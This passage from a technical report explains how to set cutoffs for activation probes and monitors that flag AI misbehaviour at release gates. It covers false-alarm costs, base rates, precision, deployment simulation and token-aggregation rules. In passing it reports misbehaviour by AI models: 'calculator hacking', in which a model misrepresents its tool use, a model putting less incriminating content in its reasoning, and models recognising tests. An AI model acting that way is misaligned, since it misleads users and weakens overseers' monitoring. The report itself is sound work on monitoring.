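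Here is what each rule does with the ten responses from the first section, four of which are violations. The implied cost for the 0.5 rule assumes that the scores are real probabilities.

| Rule | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cutoff | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag above 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| Best F1 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Best Youden's index | 1.5 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
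| At most 20% false alarms | not stated | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest total cost | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0 | 3 |

Only the last rule catches violation G. Lowering the cutoff from 0.60 to 0.30 prevents one miss and adds two false alarms, so it is worthwhile whenever a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. Few developers would set that ratio below two for a serious violation, but a developer who used any of the three defaults would not have had to consider the ratio at all.

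### What does a false alarm cost at a release gate?

False alarms most obviously waste reviewers' time. If a probe flags 5% of 1,000 harmless responses and each flagged response takes ten minutes to read, reviewers lose a little over eight hours, which is a small loss compared with releasing a dangerous model.

Delaying a release can cost much more than reading a flagged response, and the release rule affects how likely a false alarm is to cause a delay. Suppose a day's delay costs $1 million and each false alarm has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing one. Each false alarm then costs $1,000 on average. The cost of a miss also depends on the release rule. If a model commits 100 violations in a test run, missing one of them will probably not change the verdict, but missing the only violation in a run clears the model. A developer therefore can't set the costs of errors on single responses without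 also deciding how flags determine the verdict.

False alarms can also make reviewers less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected commands that a coding agent wanted to run. The experimenters replaced one command in each session with a clearly dangerous one, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a practice environment, where they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was making the case for its own automated alternative. Reviewers whose whole job is to read flags should do better, but the decline over a session suggests that they might also become less careful when a gate produces hundreds of flags.

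Similar evidence comes from medicine. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed more than a million reminders about recommended care shown to 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for each five-point increase in the percentage of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and clinicians didn't become less responsive to new reminders over the following months. The study was observational, and ignoring a reminder is sometimes the right decision, but the results suggest that a developer should group flags from near-identical test prompts so that reviewers don't see the same problem repeatedly. In the review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs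 in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 of 48 studies of alerts found mainly negative effects, and staff sometimes ignored alarms or turned them off.

The cost formula treats C_FA, the cost of a false alarm, as constant, but it rises as reviewers tire from handling more flags. Lowering the cutoff can even reduce the number of violations they confirm. Suppose a probe flags 70% of violations at a strict cutoff and 95% at a loose one. If reviewers recognise 17% of the real violations among the flags when flags are few and 5% when there are many, as in Anthropic's experiment, they would confirm about 12% of all violations with the strict cutoff and about 5% with the loose one.

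A developer can also make false alarms less disruptive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when the classifier blocks a coding agent's action, the agent can look for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session. At a release gate, reviewers could read flags while other preparations continue, so that a false alarm causes no delay.

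### How Google DeepMind chose the cutoffs for its Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues found their cutoff by experiment, using the weighted average of error rates described in the first section. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. These weights apply to rates, and harmless prompts greatly outnumber attacks, so one missed attack can still count for more than one false alarm. If 35 prompts in 100,000 were attacks (an invented figure), one missed attack would count as much as about 286 false alarms.

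The researchers had first given missed attacks a weight of 1, and changed it because the probes missed too many. For the probe design they selected, the change had these effects on the test data:

| Error | Weight of 1 for misses | Weight of 5 for misses |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on short ordinary prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks that a language model had disguised | 69.6% | 42.5% |

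Revising the weights was reasonable, since it is hard to judge a cost ratio before seeing the errors it leads to. A developer setting up a release gate should make such revisions using earlier models, because changing the weights after seeing the new model's scores would let the developer choose whether it passes.

Google DeepMind's researchers also tested a cascade with two cutoffs. The probe alone clears prompts below the lower cutoff and flags those above the upper one, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. To find the best pair of cutoffs, the researchers first sent every prompt to the language model. They then reassigned prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range, starting where this added the least error per language model call avoided. They set the two cutoffs independently, so the middle band doesn't have to be symmetrical.

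The selected probe alone had a weighted test error of 2.64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had 2.04%. Kramár and colleagues report that the cascade had a lower error than either, at about one-fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. They show the cascade's error only on a chart, where its wide error bars overlap those of the alternatives, so the cost saving is much better established than the accuracy gain. They also report the share of prompts sent to Flash at the best setting inconsistently, as 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix.

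A second stage can also increase misses, depending on which cases it receives. The classifier in Anthropic's coding tool has a fast first stage that wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real dangerous ones. A slower second stage re-examines only the actions that the first stage blocked, so it can remove blocks but can't add any. It reduced false alarms to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%, measured on just 52 dangerous actions. The Gemini cascade instead sends a band of uncertain cases to the language model, which can catch attacks that the probe alone would have let through.

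The cost formula can also set two cutoffs, with the responses between them sent for review. Suppose a review costs 1 unit and is always correct, holding a model back over an unreviewed false alarm costs 100, and a miss costs 1,000. If p is the probability that a response is bad, a review has a lower expected cost than clearing the response when p is above 0.1%, and a lower expected cost than holding the model back without review when p is below 99%. Reviewers should therefore read every response between those two cutoffs. With costs like these, the probe is mainly useful for identifying responses that don't need review.

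## What does an alarm mean when the behaviour is rare?

When violations are rare, most flags are false alarms, even if the probe seldom makes a mistake. Precision, the share of flagged responses that are violations, depends on the base rate of violations as well as the probe's error rates. A developer who knows only the error rates therefore can't tell how likely a flag is to be correct.

### Calculating precision

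As in the previous section, π is the base rate, R₁ the detection rate and R₀ the false alarm rate. Out of all responses, a share π × R₁ are violations that the probe flags, and a share (1 − π) × R₀ are harmless responses that it flags. Bayes' rule then gives

precision = π × R₁ / (π × R₁ + (1 − π) × R₀)

Suppose a model gives 100,000 responses, of which 35 are violations, and the probe has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The expected counts, rounded to whole responses, are:

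| | Violations | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 33 | 1,000 | 1,033 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 98,965 | 98,967 |
| Total | 35 | 99,965 | 100,000 |

Precision is 33 out of 1,033, or about 3%. A flag is strong evidence, because it makes a violation about 90 times more probable. But the probability was only 0.035% before the flag, so a flagged response is still almost certainly harmless.

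If the false alarm rate were 0.05% and the detection rate stayed at 95%, the probe would raise about 50 false alarms and precision would be 40%. If the stricter cutoff also reduced detection to 50%, precision would be 26%, still far better than 3%, but the probe would miss half of the violations. As a rule of thumb, more than half of the flags are correct only if the false alarm rate is lower than the base rate, which here is about 1 in 3,000.

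The same probe with the same cutoff can have almost any precision, depending on how common violations are. With a detection rate of 95%:

| Violations per 100,000 responses | Precision at 1% false alarms | Precision at 0.05% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 3% | 40% |
| 100 | 9% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 91% | over 99% |

When the behaviour is rare, almost all unflagged responses are harmless, even if the probe doesn't work. In the worked example, 99.998% of them are harmless, but the figure would still be 99.965% if the probe never flagged anything.

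Low precision is tolerable if someone reads the flags. Reading 1,033 flags at ten minutes each would take about 172 hours. A release rule that counts unread flags is much riskier, because at 3% precision about 97% of them are false alarms.

### Intrusion alarms and lie detectors

Axelsson described this problem in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In the paper's example, a small network logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. If the false alarm rate were 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of 66%, meaning that 66% of its alarms would be real. A detector that caught 70% would have a precision of 58%. If the false alarm rate were 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 2% even if the detector caught every intrusion.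 Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit how useful these systems can be.

Some detectors in published tests came close to the required false alarm rate, but several others had rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. Axelsson suspected that one major evaluation made false alarms look rarer than they would be in use, because its harmless traffic varied too little. Axelsson also believed that most operators would stop trusting a system by the time half its alarms were false, but based that estimate on studies of power stations and factories because nobody had run the experiment for intrusion detection. The base rate was also an assumption.

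The US government had the same problem when it used polygraphs, or lie detectors, to look for spies among its employees. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. It assumes the polygraph has an accuracy index of 0.90, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.90, and compares two cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees who fail | Precision |
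|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 5% |

The stricter cutoff classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly. The National Research Council thought even an index of 0.90 was higher than the research supported, and concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees.

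Medicine also uses imperfect screening tests, but for very rare diseases, either the test is much more accurate than a polygraph or doctors have a better follow-up test. The polygraph had no such follow-up, so the National Research Council advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate.

A release gate is in a better position, at least for some violations, because reviewers can read the flagged response, check the logs and run the task again. These checks will often settle whether a model falsified a report. Suppose that they confirm 90% of the real violations and wrongly confirm 2% of the false alarms. That leaves about 30 of the 33 real flags and 20 of the 1,000 false ones, which raises precision from 3% to 60%. This assumes that the features that caused the probe's false alarms don't also mislead the reviewers. The improvement would also be smaller for a question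 such as whether a model intended to deceive, which reading the response may not settle.

Testing where violations are more likely also raises precision. The US Department of Energy later cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. If half of the ten hypothetical spies worked in the 1,000 most sensitive jobs, the stricter cutoff would catch one of those five and fail about four loyal employees, a precision of 20%. Developers similarly test models on tasks that make misbehaviour more likely, but the resulting precision applies only to those tasks.

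### Estimating the base rate from the flags

All these calculations start from a known base rate. A developer who has only a flag count might try to estimate the base rate from it. The share of responses flagged is a poor estimate on its own, as Rogan and Gladen showed for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). In the worked example, that share is 1.033%, about 30 times the true base rate.

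Their correction follows from adding up the two kinds of flag. If f is the share of responses that the probe flags, then

f = π × R₁ + (1 − π) × R₀

and solving for the base rate gives

π = (f − R₀) / (R₁ − R₀)

With a flag rate of 1.033%, the numerator is 0.033% and the denominator is 94%, which gives the correct answer of 0.035%, or 35 in 100,000.

The trouble is that the formula subtracts about 1,000 expected false alarms from 1,033 flags, and a small error in the first number is large compared with the difference. Suppose the developer knows only that the false alarm rate is between 0.9% and 1.1%:

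| Assumed false alarm rate | Estimated violations per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 141 |
| 1.0% | 35 |
| 1.1% | −71 |

A negative number of violations is impossible, so the last estimate has to be read as zero. The same 1,033 flags therefore fit anything from no violations to about 140. Even if the false alarm rate were known exactly, the number of flags would still vary by chance from one run to the next, by about 63 in either direction, which shifts the estimate by about 67 violations.

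A stricter cutoff narrows the estimate a great deal. If the false alarm rate is between 0.045% and 0.055%, which is the same relative uncertainty, and there are 83 flags, the estimate is between 30 and 40 before allowing for chance. But a developer needs many more labelled harmless responses to measure such a low rate that precisely.

Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that the correction often gives impossible negative rates in disease surveys, and that people often apply it as if they knew the test's error rates exactly. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a language model that judged whether recommended products existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, three of the four corrected rates were negative, because one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labelled examples.

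A probe that barely separates violations from harmless responses makes the problem worse. The denominator of the fraction is Youden's index, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when this index is small. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that if the two rates are equal, the denominator is zero and the flags contain no information about the base rate.

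For a release gate, a low detection rate is the more dangerous weakness. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language-model judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in an AI agent's conversations. If a judge that weak flags one turn in ten, the true defect rate could be from 29% to 56%. This range is only a rough illustration, because calculating it requires the detection rate per turn, and the study measured detection per kind of defect. In one part of the study the judge flagged nothing, so no correction can recover the true rate there.

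A developer can avoid the subtraction by having people read the flagged responses. If reviewers confirm 33 violations among the 1,033 flags, dividing 33 by the detection rate of 95% gives an estimate of about 35 violations in total, without using the false alarm rate. The estimate still depends on the reviewers' accuracy and the detection rate, but a 10% error in the detection rate changes it by only about 10%. This method is nearly always better when violations are rare, because the subtraction is then so unreliable.

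### Where can a base rate come from before release?

Before release, a developer can't measure the base rate of violations in ordinary use. Labelling a random sample of responses by hand seldom helps, because if the base rate were 35 in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 would contain no violations about 70% of the time. The developer can start from the previous model's rate, or from published rates of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in models with downloadable weights. Judging the whole model requires a different base rate, the share of candidate models that are flawed.

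OpenAI has developed a more direct method. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replay real conversations with the new model:

1. They take a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next response in place of the old one.
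3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. A language model with fixed instructions labels each response for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of positive labels is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same instructions to real traffic and compare the results.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, ranging from harassment to lying about the use of tools. The typical forecast was fairly close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

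Assuming that nothing will change is also a good forecast, because many rates barely move between models. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than the previous model's rate in 11 of the 20 categories, and it was no better on the study's overall score. But it was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Categories with such large changes matter most to a release decision, although the developer doesn't know beforehand which they are. The researchers revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but before they looked at the results.

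The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, down from 11.0 for the previous model, but the observed rate more than tripled to 35.2. If a miss is counted as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula in the previous section gives a likelihood-ratio cutoff of 59 at the predicted rate and 2.8 at the observed rate. The probe would have missed more violations with the higher cutoff.

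To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own traffic, which removes any error due to changes in what users ask. Most of the largest errors remained. They concluded that the main problem was the simulated environment, which differed from the real one in ways that affected the model's behaviour. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the software they used to generate responses caused the problem, and say they have since fixed it. An audit of simulated conversations would also have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This is encouraging, but the researchers ran that audit afterwards, and it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

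The observed rates are rates of positive labels and haven't been corrected for the labelling model's mistakes. If that model wrongly put one harmless response in 10,000 into a category, it would add about 10 cases per 100,000, tripling a true rate of 5. Using the same labels before and after release tests the forecast fairly, but it doesn't guarantee that the base rate is right. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, simulated conversations showed more fabricated facts than before, and the company suspected that its removal of identifying details was producing false positives.

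Errors of this kind also affect comparisons between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier model Sol. If some of the flags were false alarms that both models triggered equally often, violations fell by more than half. For example, if Sol had 100 flags and Astra had 50, and 40 of each were false alarms, violations would have fallen from 60 to 10. But Astra is also less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. To the extent that the monitor relied on that reasoning, it may have caught a smaller share of Astra's violations, which would make the real improvement smaller than the flags suggest.

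Simulating a coding agent is harder than simulating a chat because the agent's actions change files and other systems. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the agent's tool responses. When this model could consult the original session, as well as the code and records of earlier tool use, a second model did no better than chance at picking out the real session. Outside evaluators can't access private traffic, but they can replay public conversations. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the researchers' estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

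No such simulation can find very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one message in 200,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The base rate for catastrophic behaviour will therefore be a judgement based on little data.

Rates also drift after release. In the GPT-5 series, rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than they changed from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI adjusted its systems during that time. The study's forecasts were also generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates, so it makes sense to calculate precision for a range of base rates. If the forecast is 35 in 100,000 and the true rate could be five times lower or higher, precision at a 0.05% false alarm rate could be anywhere from 12% to 77%.

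### Why tests that provoke failures give the wrong base rate

Developers often test a model on prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly. The failure rate on these prompts is far higher than in ordinary use, and the difference varies too much to correct for. Williams and colleagues report both rates for GPT-5.4:

| Category | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures per 100,000 responses in use | Ratio |
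|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | none |

The ratio differs between categories, so a developer can't divide by a single number to get the base rate. On the difficult prompts, violent content appears more than twice as often as sexual content, but in use it is about an eighth as common. The difficult prompts also produced no failures for non-violent wrongdoing, which does occur in use.

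A separate ratio for each category doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers used three earlier models to estimate how results on difficult prompts relate to real rates, then applied that relationship to GPT-5.4. For non-violent wrongdoing, it predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4. Deployment simulation was closer in six of the nine comparable categories, though the researchers corrected the estimates from difficult prompts after seeing the outcomes, so the comparison was no longer blind. Difficult prompts can even get the direction of a change wrong. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, failures involving violent wrongdoing fell from 4.1% to 2.1% on difficult prompts but rose from 19.7 to 24.9 per 100,000 in use.

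Evaluation awareness, by contrast, can make violations look too rare. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of sessions in each group of traditional tests as tests. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones as tests.

OpenAI states in the GPT-5.5 system card that error rates on its difficult prompts don't represent ordinary traffic. For harassment, it reports that the model failed on 17.8% of the difficult prompts and, in a simulated estimate, on 0.056% of conversation turns. Difficult prompts are still useful because they produce enough violations to measure a detection rate and can expose failures too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary traffic.

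A developer has to set the release rule for the kind of prompts used in the test. Suppose a harassment probe has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1% on both difficult and ordinary prompts, and the developer runs GPT-5.4 on 1,000 of each. The difficult prompts would produce about 207 flags, 96% of them correct. The ordinary prompts would produce about 11, nearly all false alarms. If the rule holds back any model with more than 20 flags, GPT-5.4 would fail on the difficult prompts and pass on the ordinary ones.

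## Should the cutoff apply to a token, a response or a whole task?

A developer should count alarms on whatever a reviewer would examine as one case. This is often a single response for a chatbot, but for an AI agent it is usually a whole task, which can contain dozens of responses and many thousands of tokens. The choice matters because every extra token or response gives the probe another chance to raise a false alarm.

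### How false alarms compound

Suppose a harmless task contains n responses, each with a probability p of a false alarm. If the alarms are independent, the probability that no response gets a flag is (1 − p)^n, so

task false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At 5% per response, a task with ten responses has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

| False alarm rate per response | 10 responses | 100 responses |
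|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A developer who wants to flag at most 5% of harmless ten-response tasks can flag only about 0.5% of harmless responses, which requires a much higher cutoff than flagging 5% of responses would.

Real alarms are rarely independent. The responses in a task share a topic, and a topic that misleads the probe once may mislead it again. Whatever the dependence, the task rate stays between two bounds:

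highest response rate ≤ task rate ≤ sum of the response rates

If a task has ten responses, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in the task is between 5% and 50%. It is 5% if false alarms always occur in all ten responses at once, and 50% if no task has more than one.

The upper bound makes it safe to divide the allowed false-alarm rate among all the checks, but the resulting cutoffs are stricter than necessary. Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, tested this on an image generator that works in 18 steps. They wanted to detect, before the last step, that the generator was reproducing a training image, with false alarms on at most 5% of runs. Dividing the 5% among the 18 steps produced false alarms on only about 2% of runs, because neighbouring steps tended to raise alarms together. The researchers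 then set a single cutoff using the highest score from each harmless run. This brought false alarms closer to the limit, at 4.4% of runs for one detector and 5.0% for another. Both methods detected more than 99% of the copied images, but the single cutoff raised alarms earlier. It also needs far less data, a minimum of 19 harmless runs instead of 359, because it doesn't require estimating a rate as low as 5% divided by 18.

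Detection rates also compound. If a task contains three violations and the probe has an independent 50% chance of detecting each, it flags the task 87.5% of the time. But some flags on bad tasks are false alarms on harmless responses. Suppose a probe never detects a real violation and has an independent 5% chance of flagging each harmless response. It would still flag 37% of tasks that contain one violation and nine harmless responses. A developer measuring detection per task should therefore check that the flag falls on the violation itself.

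### Why the unit comes before the cutoff

A 5% false-alarm budget requires a much higher cutoff if it applies to tasks than if it applies to responses. A developer who sets the cutoff on responses but then counts flagged tasks will get far more false alarms than planned. A developer who picks the unit after seeing the results can report whichever rate looks better, since the same probe may have a false-alarm rate of 5% per response and 40% per task.

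*ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that repeatedly checks an AI agent's maintenance decisions over a machine's life, with a 5% limit on false abstentions. With cutoffs set on individual time windows, false abstentions averaged 9.8% on simulated machines that ran until they failed, and also exceeded the limit on data from test engines. Setting the cutoffs on whole machine histories brought the rate below 5% for every monitor on both sets of test engines.

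When defining the unit, the developer also has to specify when to check the score. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tracked a probe's running average as a language model worked through problems. On some correct solutions, the average briefly crossed the cutoff early on and then settled below it, while on solutions with an error it crossed and stayed above. A monitor that raises an alarm at any crossing would therefore flag some correct solutions that a check at the end would pass. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for checking AI agents step by step, accounts for this by treating a successful run as a false alarm if its score ever crosses the cutoff, however many steps the run takes.

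### The aggregation rules

An aggregation rule turns token scores into one score for the unit. Let s₁, s₂, …, sₙ be the token scores before the sigmoid. As an example, take a response with eight tokens and these invented scores, where the fourth and fifth tokens are a brief violation:

−2, −1, 0, 4, 3, −1, −2, −1

Under the **last-token** rule, the response's score is sₙ, here −1. The model has processed the whole response by that point, so the last token's activation may summarise what came before. If it doesn't, the rule misses everything earlier, as happens here.

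**Mean.** The score is

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

which is 0 here. The mean suits behaviour that runs through a whole response, but it dilutes a brief violation. If 20 suspicious tokens each score 5 points higher than the rest, they raise the mean of a 200-token response by 0.5 and that of a 20,000-token response by 0.005.

The **maximum** method uses the highest token score, here 4. Harmless text doesn't dilute this score, but a single misleading word can trigger a false alarm, and the maximum tends to rise with length. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of exceeding the cutoff, the false alarm rate is 0.2% for a 200-token response, almost 10% for 10,000 tokens and nearly 100% for 900,000 tokens.

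**Maximum of rolling means.** This rule averages every run of T neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average:

maximum over i of (sᵢ + … + sᵢ₊T₋₁) / T

With T = 2, the score is 3.5, from the fourth and fifth tokens. One odd word now has less effect, but the developer has to choose T. Averaging dilutes a violation much shorter than the window, and the score still tends to rise with the length of the text, though more slowly.

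**Exponential moving average (EMA).** This is a running average in which older tokens gradually lose weight:

Eⱼ = α × sⱼ + (1 − α) × Eⱼ₋₁, starting from E₀ = 0

The score is the highest value of E. With α = 0.5 it is 2.4, at the fifth token. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced this rule for probes in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* because the mean missed short dangerous passages in long inputs. They trained the probe on mean activations and used the moving average only for scoring. They also applied the sigmoid to each token before averaging. At α = 0.5, the latest two tokens carry 75% of the weight, so the rule behaves much like a maximum over very short windows and shares its weakness on long texts.

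**Softmax weighting.** This is a weighted mean in which tokens with higher scores count for more. The weight of token j is

rⱼ = e^(sⱼ/φ) / (e^(s₁/φ) + … + e^(sₙ/φ))

and the score is r₁s₁ + … + rₙsₙ. The temperature φ moves the rule between the maximum (when φ is very small) and the mean (when it is very large). The example scores 3.6 with φ = 1 and 1.0 with φ = 5. Depending on the temperature, the rule can therefore be oversensitive to single words or dilute a violation in a long text.

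**Attention weighting** uses the same formula, but the weights come from a second set of scores, aⱼ = q · hⱼ, where hⱼ is the token's activation and q is another list of numbers learned in training. The probe can then learn to give large weights to tokens that don't look suspicious. If aⱼ is 2 for the fourth and fifth tokens and 0 for the rest, the example scores 2.2. If the large weights go to the last two tokens instead, it scores −0.9, so the probe can miss a violation by weighting the wrong tokens.

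**MultiMax.** Kramár and colleagues' rule uses several sets of weights, called heads, each of which gives every token its own score. The rule takes the highest score from each head and adds them up:

(highest score from head 1) + (highest score from head 2) + …

Suppose the scores above come from one head, and a second head's highest score is 2, at the fifth token. Adding the two heads' maximum scores gives 6. Different heads can detect different signs of a violation, but each adds another maximum that can rise as the text gets longer.

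The table compares the original sequence with two variations. In one, 92 harmless tokens, each scoring −1, follow the violation. In the other, the response is harmless but has one misleading word, so the fourth token still scores 4 but the fifth drops from 3 to −1. For MultiMax, the second head's highest score drops from 2 to 1 in that response.

| Rule | Brief violation | Violation in a longer text | Harmless, one misleading word |
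|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | 0 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Maximum of rolling means (T = 2) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| EMA (α = 0.5) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Softmax (φ = 1) | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Softmax (φ = 5) | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Attention | 2.2 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| MultiMax (two heads) | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Only the rolling means, the moving average and MultiMax allow a cutoff that flags both violations and passes the harmless response. Rolling means leave the widest gap between the violations and the harmless response, but only because the window happens to match the violation's length exactly. Softmax weighting with φ = 1 gives the harmless response the highest score of the three responses, because the fifth token's score of 3, although suspicious, pulls the weighted mean below 4.

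### Comparisons on short texts

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six of these rules in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, leaving out the moving average and MultiMax. They built probes to detect conversations in which an AI model's output could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations, using activations from one layer of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, and tested them on existing datasets.

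Attention weighting did best overall, with softmax weighting and the mean close behind, and the last token did consistently poorly. According to the researchers, this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means came close to the best methods only on a set of medical dialogues, perhaps because specific words showed which of those were high-stakes. That set had just 86 test examples, so this is weak evidence. Even the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false alarm rate of 1%.

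The attention probe's mistakes resemble those in the invented example. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". In another text, "jammer" had a high score, but the probe gave more weight to the harmless-looking words "research" and "purposes" and passed the text.

Other studies rank the rules differently. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which concerns false statements by language models, taking the maximum of each feature across tokens beat taking the mean for all 12 combinations of model and dataset. A plausible reason is that a single wrong name or date can make an answer false. But in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the maximum did worse than the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. The researchers had fitted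 those probes on last-token activations, and they attribute the loss to applying them to all the other tokens. A developer who changes the rule may therefore need to retrain the probe.

Taking the mean over tokens can also shift the cutoff without anyone noticing. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes probes that compared two versions of a claim whose activations differed only at the last token, so the mean only divided that difference by the claim's length. Probes fitted on claims of one length then had the wrong cutoff for claims of another. Removing the division reduced the share of claims that one probe labelled true on one dataset from 66% to 55%.

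### Google DeepMind's test on long inputs

Kramár and colleagues tested how well the rules work on very long inputs. They trained most of their cyber misuse probes on short prompts and chose the cutoffs on short prompts too. They made the long test prompts by adding whole code repositories to short harmless or harmful prompts. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Rule | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed long attacks |
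|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| EMA | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of rolling means, with attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The mean and attention weighting missed nearly all the long attacks, as expected from dilution. Kramár and colleagues write that attention weighting raises too many false alarms on long inputs, but it raised none in these results. The moving average and MultiMax caught nearly all the attacks, but their false alarm rates rose sharply with length. With 20 heads, MultiMax's false alarm rate rose from about one ordinary prompt in 100 to four in five as length increased.

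The researchers chose the maximum of rolling means with attention, which computes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It did nearly as well on long prompts as the attention probe trained on them. Training on long prompts took 22 times the resources.

These results are strong evidence against using the mean to find a short harmful passage in a very long input. They are weaker evidence against the moving average and MultiMax, because the cutoffs came from short prompts. A higher cutoff would have reduced the false alarms, and a rule that missed under 2% of attacks may have been able to use one without missing too many more. MultiMax results also varied widely between training runs. A release gate that scores an agent's own long transcripts would need its own test.

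### Requiring evidence from several places

Averaging over a short window may not be enough when harmless text is full of alarming vocabulary, as in a discussion between biologists. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained probes to rely on more of the text. They averaged token scores over windows of 16 tokens and based the training score on the mean of the K highest windows:

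training score = (sum of the K highest window averages) / K

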